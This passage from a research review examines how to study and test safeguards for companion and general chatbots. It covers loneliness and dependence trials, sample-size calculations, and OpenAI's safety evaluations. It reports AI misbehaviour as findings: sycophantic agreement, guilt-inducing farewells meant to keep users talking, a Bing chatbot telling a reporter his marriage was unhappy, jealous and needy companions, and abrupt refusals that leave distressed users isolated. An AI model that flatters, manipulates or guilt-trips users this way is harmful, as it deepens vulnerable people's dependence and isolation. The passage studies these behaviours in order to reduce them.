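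The researchers have answered a similar question about the human baseline from Meng (2026), who raised methodological questions in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*. They replied that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. An adviser should disagree more often than an assistant, and many users treat one chatbot as both, so any single human baseline is imperfect. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison with Reddit, but it also supports Tappin's point that the result depends on the baseline.

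The effect is more clearly a harm in the imagined conflicts, because the researchers took them from Reddit posts in which users had judged the poster to be wrong. In the live experiment, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Still, the study is useful to developers deciding how agreeable to make a chatbot, because they need to compare two versions of it. It would be more useful with a third version that disagreed politely when there was reason to.

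In research on loneliness, the measured effect of a chatbot depends on what it is compared with. Tappin describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the chatbot and stranger groups, and did not fall in the other two. De Freitas describes another study in which texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, although participants had met that person briefly face to face.

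| Comparison | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | Does having the chatbot make any difference? | People may feel worse because they are on a waiting list, or better because they expect the chatbot to help. |
| A different chatbot | Which version is safer? | Both versions could be better or worse than having none. |
| Another person | Can a chatbot replace human company or advice? | A stranger, a close friend and a therapist would give different results. |
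| The user's usual alternative | How does using chatbots change people's lives? | Researchers first have to find out what people would have done instead. |

In a well-known trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, users' symptoms improved more over four weeks than those of people waiting for access. Tappin points out that being told to wait may itself make symptoms worse, which would exaggerate the chatbot's benefit.

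The EU's ban on manipulative AI raises the same question, because it applies when a person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made. According to Tappin, neither the AI Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" means, so a court could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot depending on the comparison it chose.

### Giving people a chatbot for several weeks

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

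Replika users reported a stronger desire for company on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a desire to connect with other people. But they asked participants only whether they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so the higher scores could also mean that participants felt more in need.

Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using the app for at least a few days, while 62% of the word-game players had kept playing. Companion chatbots are therefore not automatically habit-forming, at least for paid volunteers who did not choose to use one. However, continued use is a weak test of dependence, because someone can play Wordle every morning without being harmed by it.

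The Flourish trial lasted six weeks and involved 486 students at three institutions. The researchers asked students in the app group to use the app at least twice a week. By the end, this group reported positive emotion 0.33 standard deviations higher than the students without the app. (By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.) The app group also reported small gains in belonging and resilience, and a slightly larger fall in loneliness. The researchers detected no effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

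These gains are encouraging but uncertain. The researchers tested about a dozen main outcomes, and the significant differences in how the groups changed over time had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. None would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The students also knew whether they had the app, and some may have reported improvement because they expected it.

Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. A third, De Freitas, advises the company, owns shares in it, and led the audit of farewells in which Flourish was the only app without manipulative replies. Independent researchers should therefore repeat both studies.

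### Assigning the version but not the hours

The largest of these trials by enrolment compared versions of ChatGPT with one another. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) asked people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished.

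The differences between versions were small. People who used the engaging voice ended about 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence, and those who used the neutral voice ended 0.07 points lower. Personal conversations led to more loneliness than open-ended ones (0.03 points on a four-point scale) but less dependence (0.06 points).

Fang and colleagues adjusted these results for how long people used the chatbot, so even these don't rest on random assignment alone. The assigned version affected that time, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day for text and 6.2 for the engaging voice. If the engaging voice makes people more dependent partly by keeping them talking, the adjustment removes that part of the harm from the estimate. Reporting the unadjusted results as well would show whether the adjustment matters.

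The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot became lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent. For each standard deviation of extra daily use, dependence was 0.10 points higher and loneliness 0.03 points higher, after allowing for people's earlier scores. But participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum, so someone having a bad month might have talked to the chatbot more and also felt lonelier. Fang and colleagues call the link a correlation in their summary, although they write in one heading that daily use "impacts" loneliness.

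Even heavy use was also modest in this trial. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours. The researchers also took their baseline measure of dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any dependence that developed in the first few days.

Average loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks of Fang and colleagues' study, and so did socialising. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT, holidays or the season caused these changes.

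Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial of personalised models, in which participants talked to the AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day, has the same gap. Participants' sense of closeness to the AI, and their views of its competence and usefulness, depended more on repeated use than on whether the model remembered them or knew their survey answers. The comparison between versions is randomised, so it is good evidence that personalisation had little effect on closeness over five days, though that may be too short for a model's memory of a person to matter much.

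### Following people who chose a companion

Trials mostly recruit people who were not looking for a companion chatbot, whereas panel studies follow people who sought one out. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the app.

How intensively people used the app at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and later use. But heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who still used the app heavily a year later reported lower well-being. Multiplying these two links gives a very small indirect association of −0.03. The corresponding figures for companionship and for sharing personal information were both −0.02.

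Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots displace human company. People who used the app more intensively spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others reported higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two figures again gives about −0.02. This fits their explanation, but they measured current app use, human contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey. Someone whose friends had moved away might have had less company, felt worse and used the app more as a result.

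A trial can also contain correlational evidence. In the Replika trial, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their relationships, with a correlation of 0.52. They mostly thought the effect was good. But participants weren't randomly assigned to see Replika as humanlike, so the correlation may exist because sociable people were more inclined to report both.

### Do the studies disagree?

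| Study | Participants | Length | Result of random assignment | Correlation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 enrolled, 981 finished | 28 days | Voice led to slightly less dependence than text, after adjustment for time | More daily use went with more dependence and loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 enrolled, 155 finished | 21 days | No significant difference from word games in loneliness or social health | Seeing Replika as humanlike went with a larger reported effect on relationships |
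| Cachia and colleagues | 486 assigned | 6 weeks | Small gains in well-being; no detectable effect on depression or anxiety | – |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 5 days | Personalisation had little effect on closeness | Views of the AI changed with repeated use |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 at the start, 439 a year later | About 12 months | No random assignment | Sustained use went with less human contact and lower well-being |

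The ChatGPT and Replika trials seem to disagree about dependence mostly because they used different kinds of evidence. The ChatGPT trial linked dependence to how much time people chose to spend with the chatbot, while the Replika trial compared the habits of people assigned to different activities. Both results could be true if companion chatbots have little effect on most people but attract, or strongly affect, a minority who use them heavily.

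The results on loneliness are harder to reconcile. Flourish reduced it slightly, while Replika had no detectable effect. Flourish recommends activities such as paying someone a compliment, whereas Replika mainly offers conversation. The comparison groups also differ, and word games may themselves lift people's mood. The Flourish participants were students during term, when a nudge to meet people might help more than usual.

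Sample size alone may explain why the trials' results differ. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the Replika trial would probably have missed an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, so its result is consistent with a small benefit. Nobody has varied the product, the population and the comparison one at a time, so the existing trials can't show which of them matters.

Differences in study length could explain why short experiments find more relief from loneliness than the Replika trial did. De Freitas reports that over a week of daily use, the relief recurred but did not accumulate. A chatbot could cheer someone up for an evening but leave their general loneliness unchanged after three weeks.

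Anyone comparing results also needs to distinguish attachment from dependence. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study in which researchers asked 89 people to talk to a chatbot about personal matters every day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

### Who drops out, and whom the average hides

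Only 39% of the people who enrolled in the ChatGPT trial finished it, and 37% of the Character.AI users returned after a year. Dropout can bias the results if the chatbot influenced who left. Suppose researchers assign 100 people to each of two chatbots, and one chatbot distresses ten of its users, who then quit. The people who remain in the two groups may look equally well, so the results would miss the harm. The results can also overstate harm if people who dislike chatbots leave and those growing dependent stay.

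Fang and colleagues also excluded people who missed three days in a row, sent few messages or did not keep to their assigned version. This ensures that the remaining participants used the chatbot as intended, but it can undo the balance between groups that random assignment created. Cachia and colleagues instead included everyone, regardless of how much they used the app. This works well only if researchers keep surveying people after they stop using the chatbot and ask them why they stopped.

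A small average effect may also hide a severe effect on a few people. Suppose that a chatbot makes one user in 100 lonelier by two points on a four-point scale and has no effect on the other 99. The average rises by only 0.02 points, about the size of the overall change in loneliness in the ChatGPT trial. It would rise by the same amount if everyone became 0.02 points lonelier, which nobody would notice. Researchers should therefore also report how many people in each group got much worse.

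Even a large trial can miss very rare harms. If none of 981 participants had a psychotic episode, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, or about 300,000 people for a product with 100 million users.

Dividing participants into groups can help when researchers have good reason to expect a chatbot to affect them differently. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt much more cared for and connected in the relationship, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. Because the survey was done only once, it can't show what caused these differences. A trial could test whether the same chatbot affects the groups differently.

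Testing whether a chatbot affects vulnerable people more than others requires many participants. Guingrich and Graziano found no sign that vulnerable people reported larger effects from Replika, but their chatbot group included only 31 vulnerable people. They also identified vulnerable people by scores for loneliness, self-esteem and mental health conditions, rather than recruiting people in a crisis.

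### What researchers cannot assign

Ethics limit how far researchers can expose vulnerable people to harm, so trials tend to involve healthier participants and milder conditions than the cases that raised public concern. In the 2025 version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues say they chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to limit distress.

Precautions can also remove the behaviour that researchers want to study. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so they changed its instructions in every condition before the main trial. That was the right decision, but their results therefore describe a model that was less likely to escalate conversations in this way.

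Researchers can often test whether a chatbot caused a change by taking the chatbot away. They could pay a randomly chosen half of a group of heavy users to stop using a companion chatbot for a month, as researchers have done with social media. Participants would fill the time in their own way, so the study would compare chatbot use with whatever they usually do instead. Tappin suggests such experiments, along with diaries of what people do during the day. If those who stopped spent more time with friends, this would support the claim that chatbots displace human company.

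The most dependent users may refuse to join a study that asks them to give up their chatbot, and losing a companion suddenly may be painful enough to hide any benefit at first. A month's break might also be too short to undo the effects of two years of use. Researchers need to monitor participants' well-being and let anyone who gets worse go back to the chatbot.

### Learning from product changes

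Companies sometimes change a chatbot in ways that researchers would never be allowed to impose. De Freitas describes a study that compared Reddit posts from before and after two such changes: Replika's removal of erotic role play and OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Users reacted negatively to both changes, but Replika users expressed more sadness and used more language that suggested poor mental health.

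This is evidence that abruptly changing a companion can hurt people who are attached to it. It doesn't show whether having the companion had made them better or worse off. People who post on Reddit may also be more upset than those who don't, and a wave of angry posts can prompt other people to post.

Changes that reach some users earlier than others would provide better evidence. Suppose a company removes guilt-inducing farewells in one region three months before the rest. In this invented example, the average dependence score falls from 2.6 to 2.3 in that region and from 2.5 to 2.4 elsewhere over the same period:

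effect = (2.3 − 2.6) − (2.4 − 2.5) = −0.2

Subtracting the change in the other region removes any effects the two regions shared equally, such as those of holidays. The method assumes that scores in both regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers can partly check by comparing earlier months. It fails if something else happened in only one region, such as a news story about chatbot addiction.

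A company could avoid most of that uncertainty by randomly choosing which users get the change to the chatbot first. It already knows who has which version and how long they use it, but it would still have to ask users, including those who have deleted the app, about their sleep, work and friendships.

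## Turning a safeguard into a hypothesis and testing it

A company can measure the effect of a product change by assigning it at random. Judging whether the change worked as a safeguard also requires stating beforehand which harm it should reduce, for whom and by how much. Most complaints about chatbots are too vague for that. For example, no trial could test the claim "Companion apps are clingy and cut people off from their friends" as worded, though it may well be true.

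### From a complaint to a causal chain

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) break such complaints into parts. They trace a trait of the companion back to possible causes and forward to possible harms. They analyse four traits in detail and fourteen others more briefly, drawing on real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction. They describe these links as hypotheses that trials could test.

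By their definition, a companion harms people if it leaves them worse off overall than they would be without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is suited to testing a safeguard, because a developer can build the more responsible version and randomly assign users to one version or the other.

One of the four traits is "high attachment anxiety", which means that the companion acts needy or jealous. In a well-known case, an early Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose, who had just mentioned a Valentine's dinner, that Roose's marriage was unhappy. The chain for this trait runs roughly as follows:

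1. Causes: a company tunes the companion to keep people talking, and its training data contain plenty of jealous talk.
2. Trait: the companion acts hurt when the user leaves or mentions friends.
3. Effects: the user sees friends less to avoid upsetting it, and gets worn out from reassuring it.

A better-designed companion would respond positively when the user says they are going out. Giving this version to some users would test whether the trait causes the effects, but it would not show where the trait came from. A company could therefore fix the replies without learning whether its engagement targets had produced the trait.

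"I need you" was the weakest manipulative message in De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment, which is some reason to expect the test to fail.

### A claim that can fail

A company might claim that "making companions more supportive of users' other relationships will promote healthier engagement". No result could refute this, because the company could interpret any change in use as healthier. It could attribute a drop in use to people spending time with friends, and a rise to people feeling supported.

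A mitigation hypothesis has to be specific enough to turn out wrong. Here is an invented one for the jealous companion:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | Replace hurt or jealous replies with replies that welcome the user's plans |
| Population | Adults who have used the app for at least an hour a day over the past month |
| Comparison | The current version of the app |
| Measure | Hours a week spent in person with friends and family, from a daily phone diary |
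| Smallest effect worth having | One more hour a week |
| Duration | Eight weeks, with a follow-up at six months |
| Side effects to watch | Loneliness, distress about the changed companion, switching to another app, not seeking help in a crisis |

Choosing the smallest effect worth having is a value judgment, and parents, clinicians and the company may disagree about it. But without that threshold, the company could present a gain of two minutes a week in a very large trial as a success, or dismiss any disappointing result by saying the trial was too small.

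Suppose that weekly hours with friends and family vary between people with a standard deviation of five hours, and that each group has 392 people. The margin of error is then about 0.7 hours either way, and the trial could end in several ways:

| Difference between groups | Plausible range | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +1.8 hours | 1.1 to 2.5 | The change achieves its target. |
| +0.9 hours | 0.2 to 1.6 | The change helps, but perhaps by less than an hour. |
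| +0.5 hours | −0.2 to 1.2 | The trial is inconclusive. |
| +0.1 hours | −0.6 to 0.8 | The hypothesis is wrong, because the range excludes a gain of an hour. |

The last two results are both "not significant", but only one of them refutes the hypothesis. The researchers also need to check that the new version gives fewer jealous replies, because otherwise the trial hasn't tested the hypothesis.

### Four tests, from cheap to slow

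The easiest test is replay. The developer takes stored messages in which users said goodbye or mentioned a friend, generates replies from the old and new versions, and counts how many from each express jealousy. OpenAI does something similar when it uses user traffic, with identifying details removed, to estimate how often a new model will produce forbidden content. Replay works less well for long conversations. Once a reply changes, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer follows from it, so the developer needs a simulated user.

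The next step is a short experiment with volunteers, which can show whether people find the new replies cold or confusing. It can also test the parts of a safeguard separately. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a trial of warnings about manipulative messages. Some participants get a briefing before they start, others get a warning when the manipulation occurs, and a control group gets neither. Some of those who get the warning can dismiss it, while the rest have to respond to it. If the trial compared only one complete package against a control group, it could not show whether the timing or the forced response mattered.

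If the experiment goes well, the company can release the change to a small random share of users, perhaps 1% and then 10%. This is the first test on people who chose the app and use it in their own way. As in any trial, the company has to keep surveying people who leave.

The last step is a follow-up after weeks or months. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 British adults talked to a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model more or less "relationship-seeking" (roughly, warm, personal and keen to bond) by adding a steering vector, an adjustable pattern, to its internal activity. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth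 session, the gap was 4 points, so a one-day test would have greatly overestimated how much people would miss the warmth.

### Fixing the rules in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, main measure, sample size and analysis before collecting the data. It prevents researchers from testing many outcomes and then presenting a chance result as the one they were looking for.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) preregistered five studies for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, including a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. They corrected for multiple comparisons and listed where they had departed from the plan. For example, they dropped a baseline question from one analysis because it was about AI chatbots in general, while the later questions were about the participant's own chatbot. They also labelled one of their most striking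 outcomes, satisfaction with real-world social life, as exploratory, so that result needs replicating more than the results for their primary outcomes do.

Researchers also need to decide in advance when they will stop collecting data. If they check the results after each fifth of the data and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, a useless safeguard will appear to work about 14% of the time instead of 5%. They can keep that rate at 5% by using a threshold of about 0.016 at each of the five checks.

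Stopping a trial because of harm should take less evidence than stopping it because of success. A trial of the less jealous companion could pause if, say, five more people using it than using the old version reported a suicidal crisis. That difference might be due to chance, so people independent of the company should then decide whether to continue.

### How many people a trial needs

By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For an average score, the number of people needed in each group depends on d, the difference between the groups in standard deviations:

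n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The jealous-companion hypothesis predicts a gain of one hour, and the standard deviation is five hours, so d = 0.2:

n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392

Detecting half the effect would take four times as many people. Dropout also raises the number needed. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, about 16% of people assigned to an AI did not complete every session. At that rate, researchers would need to recruit about 465 people per group. At the dropout rate of the 28-day ChatGPT trial, they would need about 1,000.

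Rare harms require far larger trials. Suppose a safeguard is supposed to cut the share of users with a serious problem from 0.15% to 0.10%. For two proportions, p₁ and p₂, the formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.001498 + 0.000999) / 0.0005² ≈ 78,000

A one-third reduction would be an excellent result, but a trial would need about 156,000 people in total to detect it. Only about 195 people would have the problem, and the trial's conclusion would depend on how many of them were in each group.

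This assumes that researchers can identify every case correctly. With the classifier from the earlier example, which catches 90% of cases and correctly clears 99% of other users, the share of flagged users would fall only from 1.13% to 1.09%. The trial would then need about 870,000 people per group, because false alarms would hide most of the difference.

A company with hundreds of millions of users could enrol that many, but a university could not. Even companies often run smaller tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that its A/B tests (comparisons of two versions on live users) have wide error bars because bad replies in sensitive conversations are rare and the tests are relatively small.

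### When a substitute measure misleads

Researchers who can't wait for 195 cases measure a more common substitute that they expect to change along with the harm, such as rule-breaking replies, dependence scores or mood. The substitute is reliable only if the safeguard reduces the harm by changing it and does not increase the harm in some other way, so a correlation with the harm is not enough.

A developer might raise the share of crisis replies containing a helpline number from 60% to 100%. If more people then call, the substitute measure has worked. If people tire of seeing the number and close the app, the score improves but nobody gets more help.

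Approval is a poor substitute, as Anthropic's user ratings suggested. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and then repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. The model was accurate 59.6% of the time with no special instructions, 81.9% when told to put accuracy before agreement, and 8.7% when told to agree with the user.

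They also randomly assigned about 400 people to use one of the versions to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, including the one that nearly always gave in. A company that chose between the versions by user satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate one.

But accuracy under pressure did not predict the other outcomes either. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their final emails. With only about 50 people per version in each study, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

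Measuring only mood right after a conversation can also mislead researchers about whether an AI's warmth is good for people. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt slightly better, by 2.5 points, right after talking to the warm versions than after talking to the cold ones. After a month, the researchers detected no benefit to emotional or social health.

### Replacing one concerning reply

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* tested a safeguard in SIM-VAIL, its audit with simulated vulnerable users. It took the first reply in a conversation that the judge scored at least 7 out of 10 for concern, then continued the conversation twice, once with that reply left in place and once with a safer rewrite.

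In an analysis of 482 branched conversations, the chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the rewrite. Across the next five turns, the difference was about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, with no clear sign of fading. Both branches share the same beginning, so easier users in one group can't explain the difference.

The improvement is real but small. The judge also saw the earlier conversation when it scored the later replies, so the safer rewrite may have made those replies look better than they were. The University of Oxford suggests that early interventions could improve "the trajectory of an entire conversation", but the researchers tracked the effect for only five turns.

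They propose turning the method into a product feature, in which a classifier would detect a risky reply and edit it before the user sees it. Such a feature would also have to leave harmless replies alone, which this experiment did not test. The senior author works for Microsoft, which funded the clinicians' ratings and makes Copilot, a chatbot the audit did not include.

### OpenAI's October 2025 update

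In October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to distress, delusions and emotional reliance. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the August version. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976, and the share for delusions, psychosis and mania rose from 0.273 to 0.926.

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the scores don't represent ordinary use. Choosing cases this way also exaggerates improvement. Suppose two models each fail in 5% of conversations, independently of each other. On a test made up of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 95%.

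Other measures suggest that the improvement was genuine, though its size varies a great deal. For emotional reliance, OpenAI reports these reductions in undesired replies (the first is calculated from its scores):

| Test | Compared with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of hard cases | August version of GPT-5 | About 95% |
| Estimate from real traffic | August version of GPT-5 | About 80% |
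| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies to hard cases | GPT-4o | 42% |

The clinicians compared the update with a different model, which may explain part of the gap. But OpenAI also used the same detailed definitions of good and bad replies to train the model and to track its performance. An automated grader that applies those definitions may score the model highly for what it learned in training, while a clinician can object to a reply for reasons the definitions left out. The clinicians came from a network that also helped OpenAI write ideal replies, so they were not fully independent either.

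The estimate from real traffic is closest to everyday use, but it is a before-and-after comparison. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models and added break reminders, so the new training may not account for the whole fall. The estimate also doesn't measure whether users slept better, saw more of their friends or got help.

A month later, OpenAI's addendum for GPT-5.1 gave the same two versions new scores on emotional reliance, 0.688 for August and 0.986 for October. The August model had not changed, so its rise from 0.507 to 0.688 must have come from a change in the test. Anyone who compared a new model's score with the old 0.507 would have mistaken some of that change for an improvement in the model.

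GPT-5.1 Instant, the next model, scored 0.945, down from 0.986, which means the failure rate nearly quadrupled, from 1.4% to 5.5%. Early A/B tests also suggested a decline, with low statistical confidence. For delusions, psychosis and mania, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version on the hard cases but possibly slightly better with real users. A developer therefore has to repeat both kinds of test with each new model.

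Outsiders can't easily check any of this. The software developer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI gives "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain.

### Safety summaries for long conversations

OpenAI also ran internal tests of its safety summaries, the short notes that carry signs of danger from one conversation to the next. OpenAI says its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long single conversations about suicide or self-harm. Across separate conversations, the improvement with GPT-5.5 Instant was 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

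These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 40% to 60%, which would leave many failures, or from 64% to 96%, which would leave few.

OpenAI tested whether the summaries made ordinary conversations worse. It found that quality stayed about the same, and that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A useful further test would look at people whom a summary wrongly describes as suicidal, because an average over ordinary chats could hide the effect on them.

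### Less agreeable and less affectionate chatbots

In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues tested a change that developers could make today. Over 12 sessions, three groups discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, while a fourth group had no assigned AI. For the neutral version, a second step removed leftover praise and agreement from each draft reply.

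By the end, people with the neutral version rated their satisfaction with their real-world social life at 5.70 out of 7, compared with 5.51 for the sycophantic version. They also had a clearer preference for taking personal problems to friends and family instead of the AI. Both differences were about 0.2 standard deviations. The neutral version may have changed how people felt about their friends, but the researchers found no difference in how much time people spent with others.

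Many users may not want this safeguard. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the version they most wanted to keep using. They mostly chose it because they felt understood, not because they thought its advice was more useful. If a company offers neutrality as an optional setting, the people who most need it may leave it off.

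Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that reducing warmth would also reduce attachment. The warm versions raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 compared with the cold versions, and raised their interest in future AI companionship by about as much. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would come to miss the AI more while liking it less. They call this pattern in the ratings a signal of dependency, but it is not a diagnosis.

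But attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting and was lower at the warmest, which people found less appealing. Toning down an extremely affectionate companion could therefore make people more attached to it. The typical model from 2025 was slightly less warm than the peak setting, so making most chatbots less warm should reduce attachment.

Making the AI too cold also had a drawback. At the end of the month, participants could choose to say goodbye to the AI. Among those who did, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

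### Friction and break reminders

Some designers try to reduce overreliance by making a chatbot harder to use. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six designs with 24 people doing short writing tasks:

- The user must write at least 20 words, and the reply is at most about half as long as the prompt.
- The user drafts an answer before seeing the chatbot's.
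- The reply is visible only while the user holds down four keys.
- The reply disappears after 15 seconds unless the user unlocks it again.
- The chatbot replies with one sentence at a time.
- The chatbot only asks questions.

All six restrictions made people feel that the writing was more their own, but increased their workload and the time they took. Effects on memory were less consistent. People changed how they worked to suit the restrictions, and sometimes put their effort into meeting the interface's requirements instead of thinking about the task. Chen and Gero did not give participants wrong advice to see whether they would catch it, so the study measures involvement, not overreliance.

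They rejected long delays because these felt punitive in a conversation. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) estimated the effect of slow answers on users of compar:IA, a site where people compare chatbots. When the first answers took twice as long as usual, the share of people who asked a second question fell by about 1.4 percentage points. There was no clear change in how many came back on another day within a week. A delay may therefore shorten a conversation without changing a habit, although visitors to a comparison site are probably not dependent on it.

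Break reminders have even less evidence behind them. OpenAI added them for long sessions but did not report their effect separately. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) cites research in which casual, non-judgmental nudges reduced teenagers' mindless use of social media. It also notes that chatbots may be harder to leave because they can produce endless new material on demand. A company could test the reminders by showing them to a random half of users with long sessions, then comparing the two groups' sleep and total weekly use. The length of the interrupted session would be a poor measure because people might come back ten minutes later.

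| Safeguard | Who set the test | Did anyone train the model towards it? | Outcomes for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing one concerning reply | SIM-VAIL's researchers | No | None, because the users were simulated |
| October 2025 update | OpenAI | Yes, with the definitions it also used for testing | None reported |
| Safety summaries | OpenAI | Yes, to use the summaries | Only preferences in ordinary chats |
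| Less agreement, three weeks | Ibrahim and colleagues | No, they used instructions and a filter | Self-reported social satisfaction, time with others, choice of adviser |
| Less agreement, short tasks | Naveed and Fain | No, they used instructions | Opinions, confidence, writing quality |
| Less warmth | Kirk and colleagues | They trained the dial to change warmth, not to improve outcomes | Attachment, mood, emotional and social health |
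| Added friction | Chen and Gero | No, they changed the interface and instructions | Workload, sense of ownership, memory |

OpenAI ran the tests closest to its real product but did not report what happened in users' lives. The academic trials measured more of these outcomes, but their participants were volunteers who used versions built for research.

### When a safeguard drives people away from help

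The SIM-VAIL researchers warn that reducing one risk can raise another, for example if a more empathetic chatbot makes people more dependent. On OpenAI's hard cases, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored better than its predecessor on delusions, psychosis and mania (0.684, up from 0.466) but worse on harassment (0.747, down from 0.815). The two models differ in many ways, so the improvement in one area may not have caused the decline in the other.

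Referrals to crisis services need particular care, because a trial that counted only calls to helplines would record a failure for some people whose immediate danger may have eased. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) collected accounts from people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. One was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", did not call, and went to sleep. Overall, 16% of respondents said they went to sleep after the conversation. The researchers consider this less desirable than getting help, but still a sign that the immediate danger had eased.

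*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) measures how many times, up to ten, a user can refuse outside help before the chatbot stops recommending it. It also records whether the chatbot asks what is keeping the person from seeking help. The second measure matters because a chatbot could get a perfect score for persistence by repeating the same phone number ten times.

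Refusing to talk can also do harm. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes users who felt rejected by sudden refusals and scripted referrals, and argues that abruptly ending a supportive conversation may leave someone in severe distress more isolated. Removing a companion altogether may be worse for people attached to it. *Understanding Teen Overreliance* notes that sudden restrictions can make users feel that their companion has died, and that the public reaction to Character.AI's restrictions on minors followed a similar pattern.

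Researchers can account for these risks in a trial by setting a limit on how much worse a side effect may get. For example, they might require that a new crisis reply reduce the share of people who contact a friend or a service by no more than five percentage points. If about 20% would normally do so, showing this with 80% power takes about 1,000 people in crisis per group. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of users a week, finding that many in one week would mean assigning about 670,000 users to each group, one receiving the new reply and the other the old. The researchers would then have to ask the people in crisis, including those who had closed the app, what they did next.

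## What transparency requirements demand and what they achieve

Proving that a safeguard works takes a large trial, usually with the company's cooperation. Lawmakers have mostly asked companies for information instead, which is easier to supply. A transparency requirement obliges a company to disclose information about its chatbot to users, the public, regulators or researchers, but not to achieve any result. US states considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed one by the end of July, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the technology commission of Virginia's legislature. Most of the bills require regular reminders that the chatbot is not human, crisis protocols and safety reports.

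### Three duties that share a name

"Transparency" can mean any of these duties:

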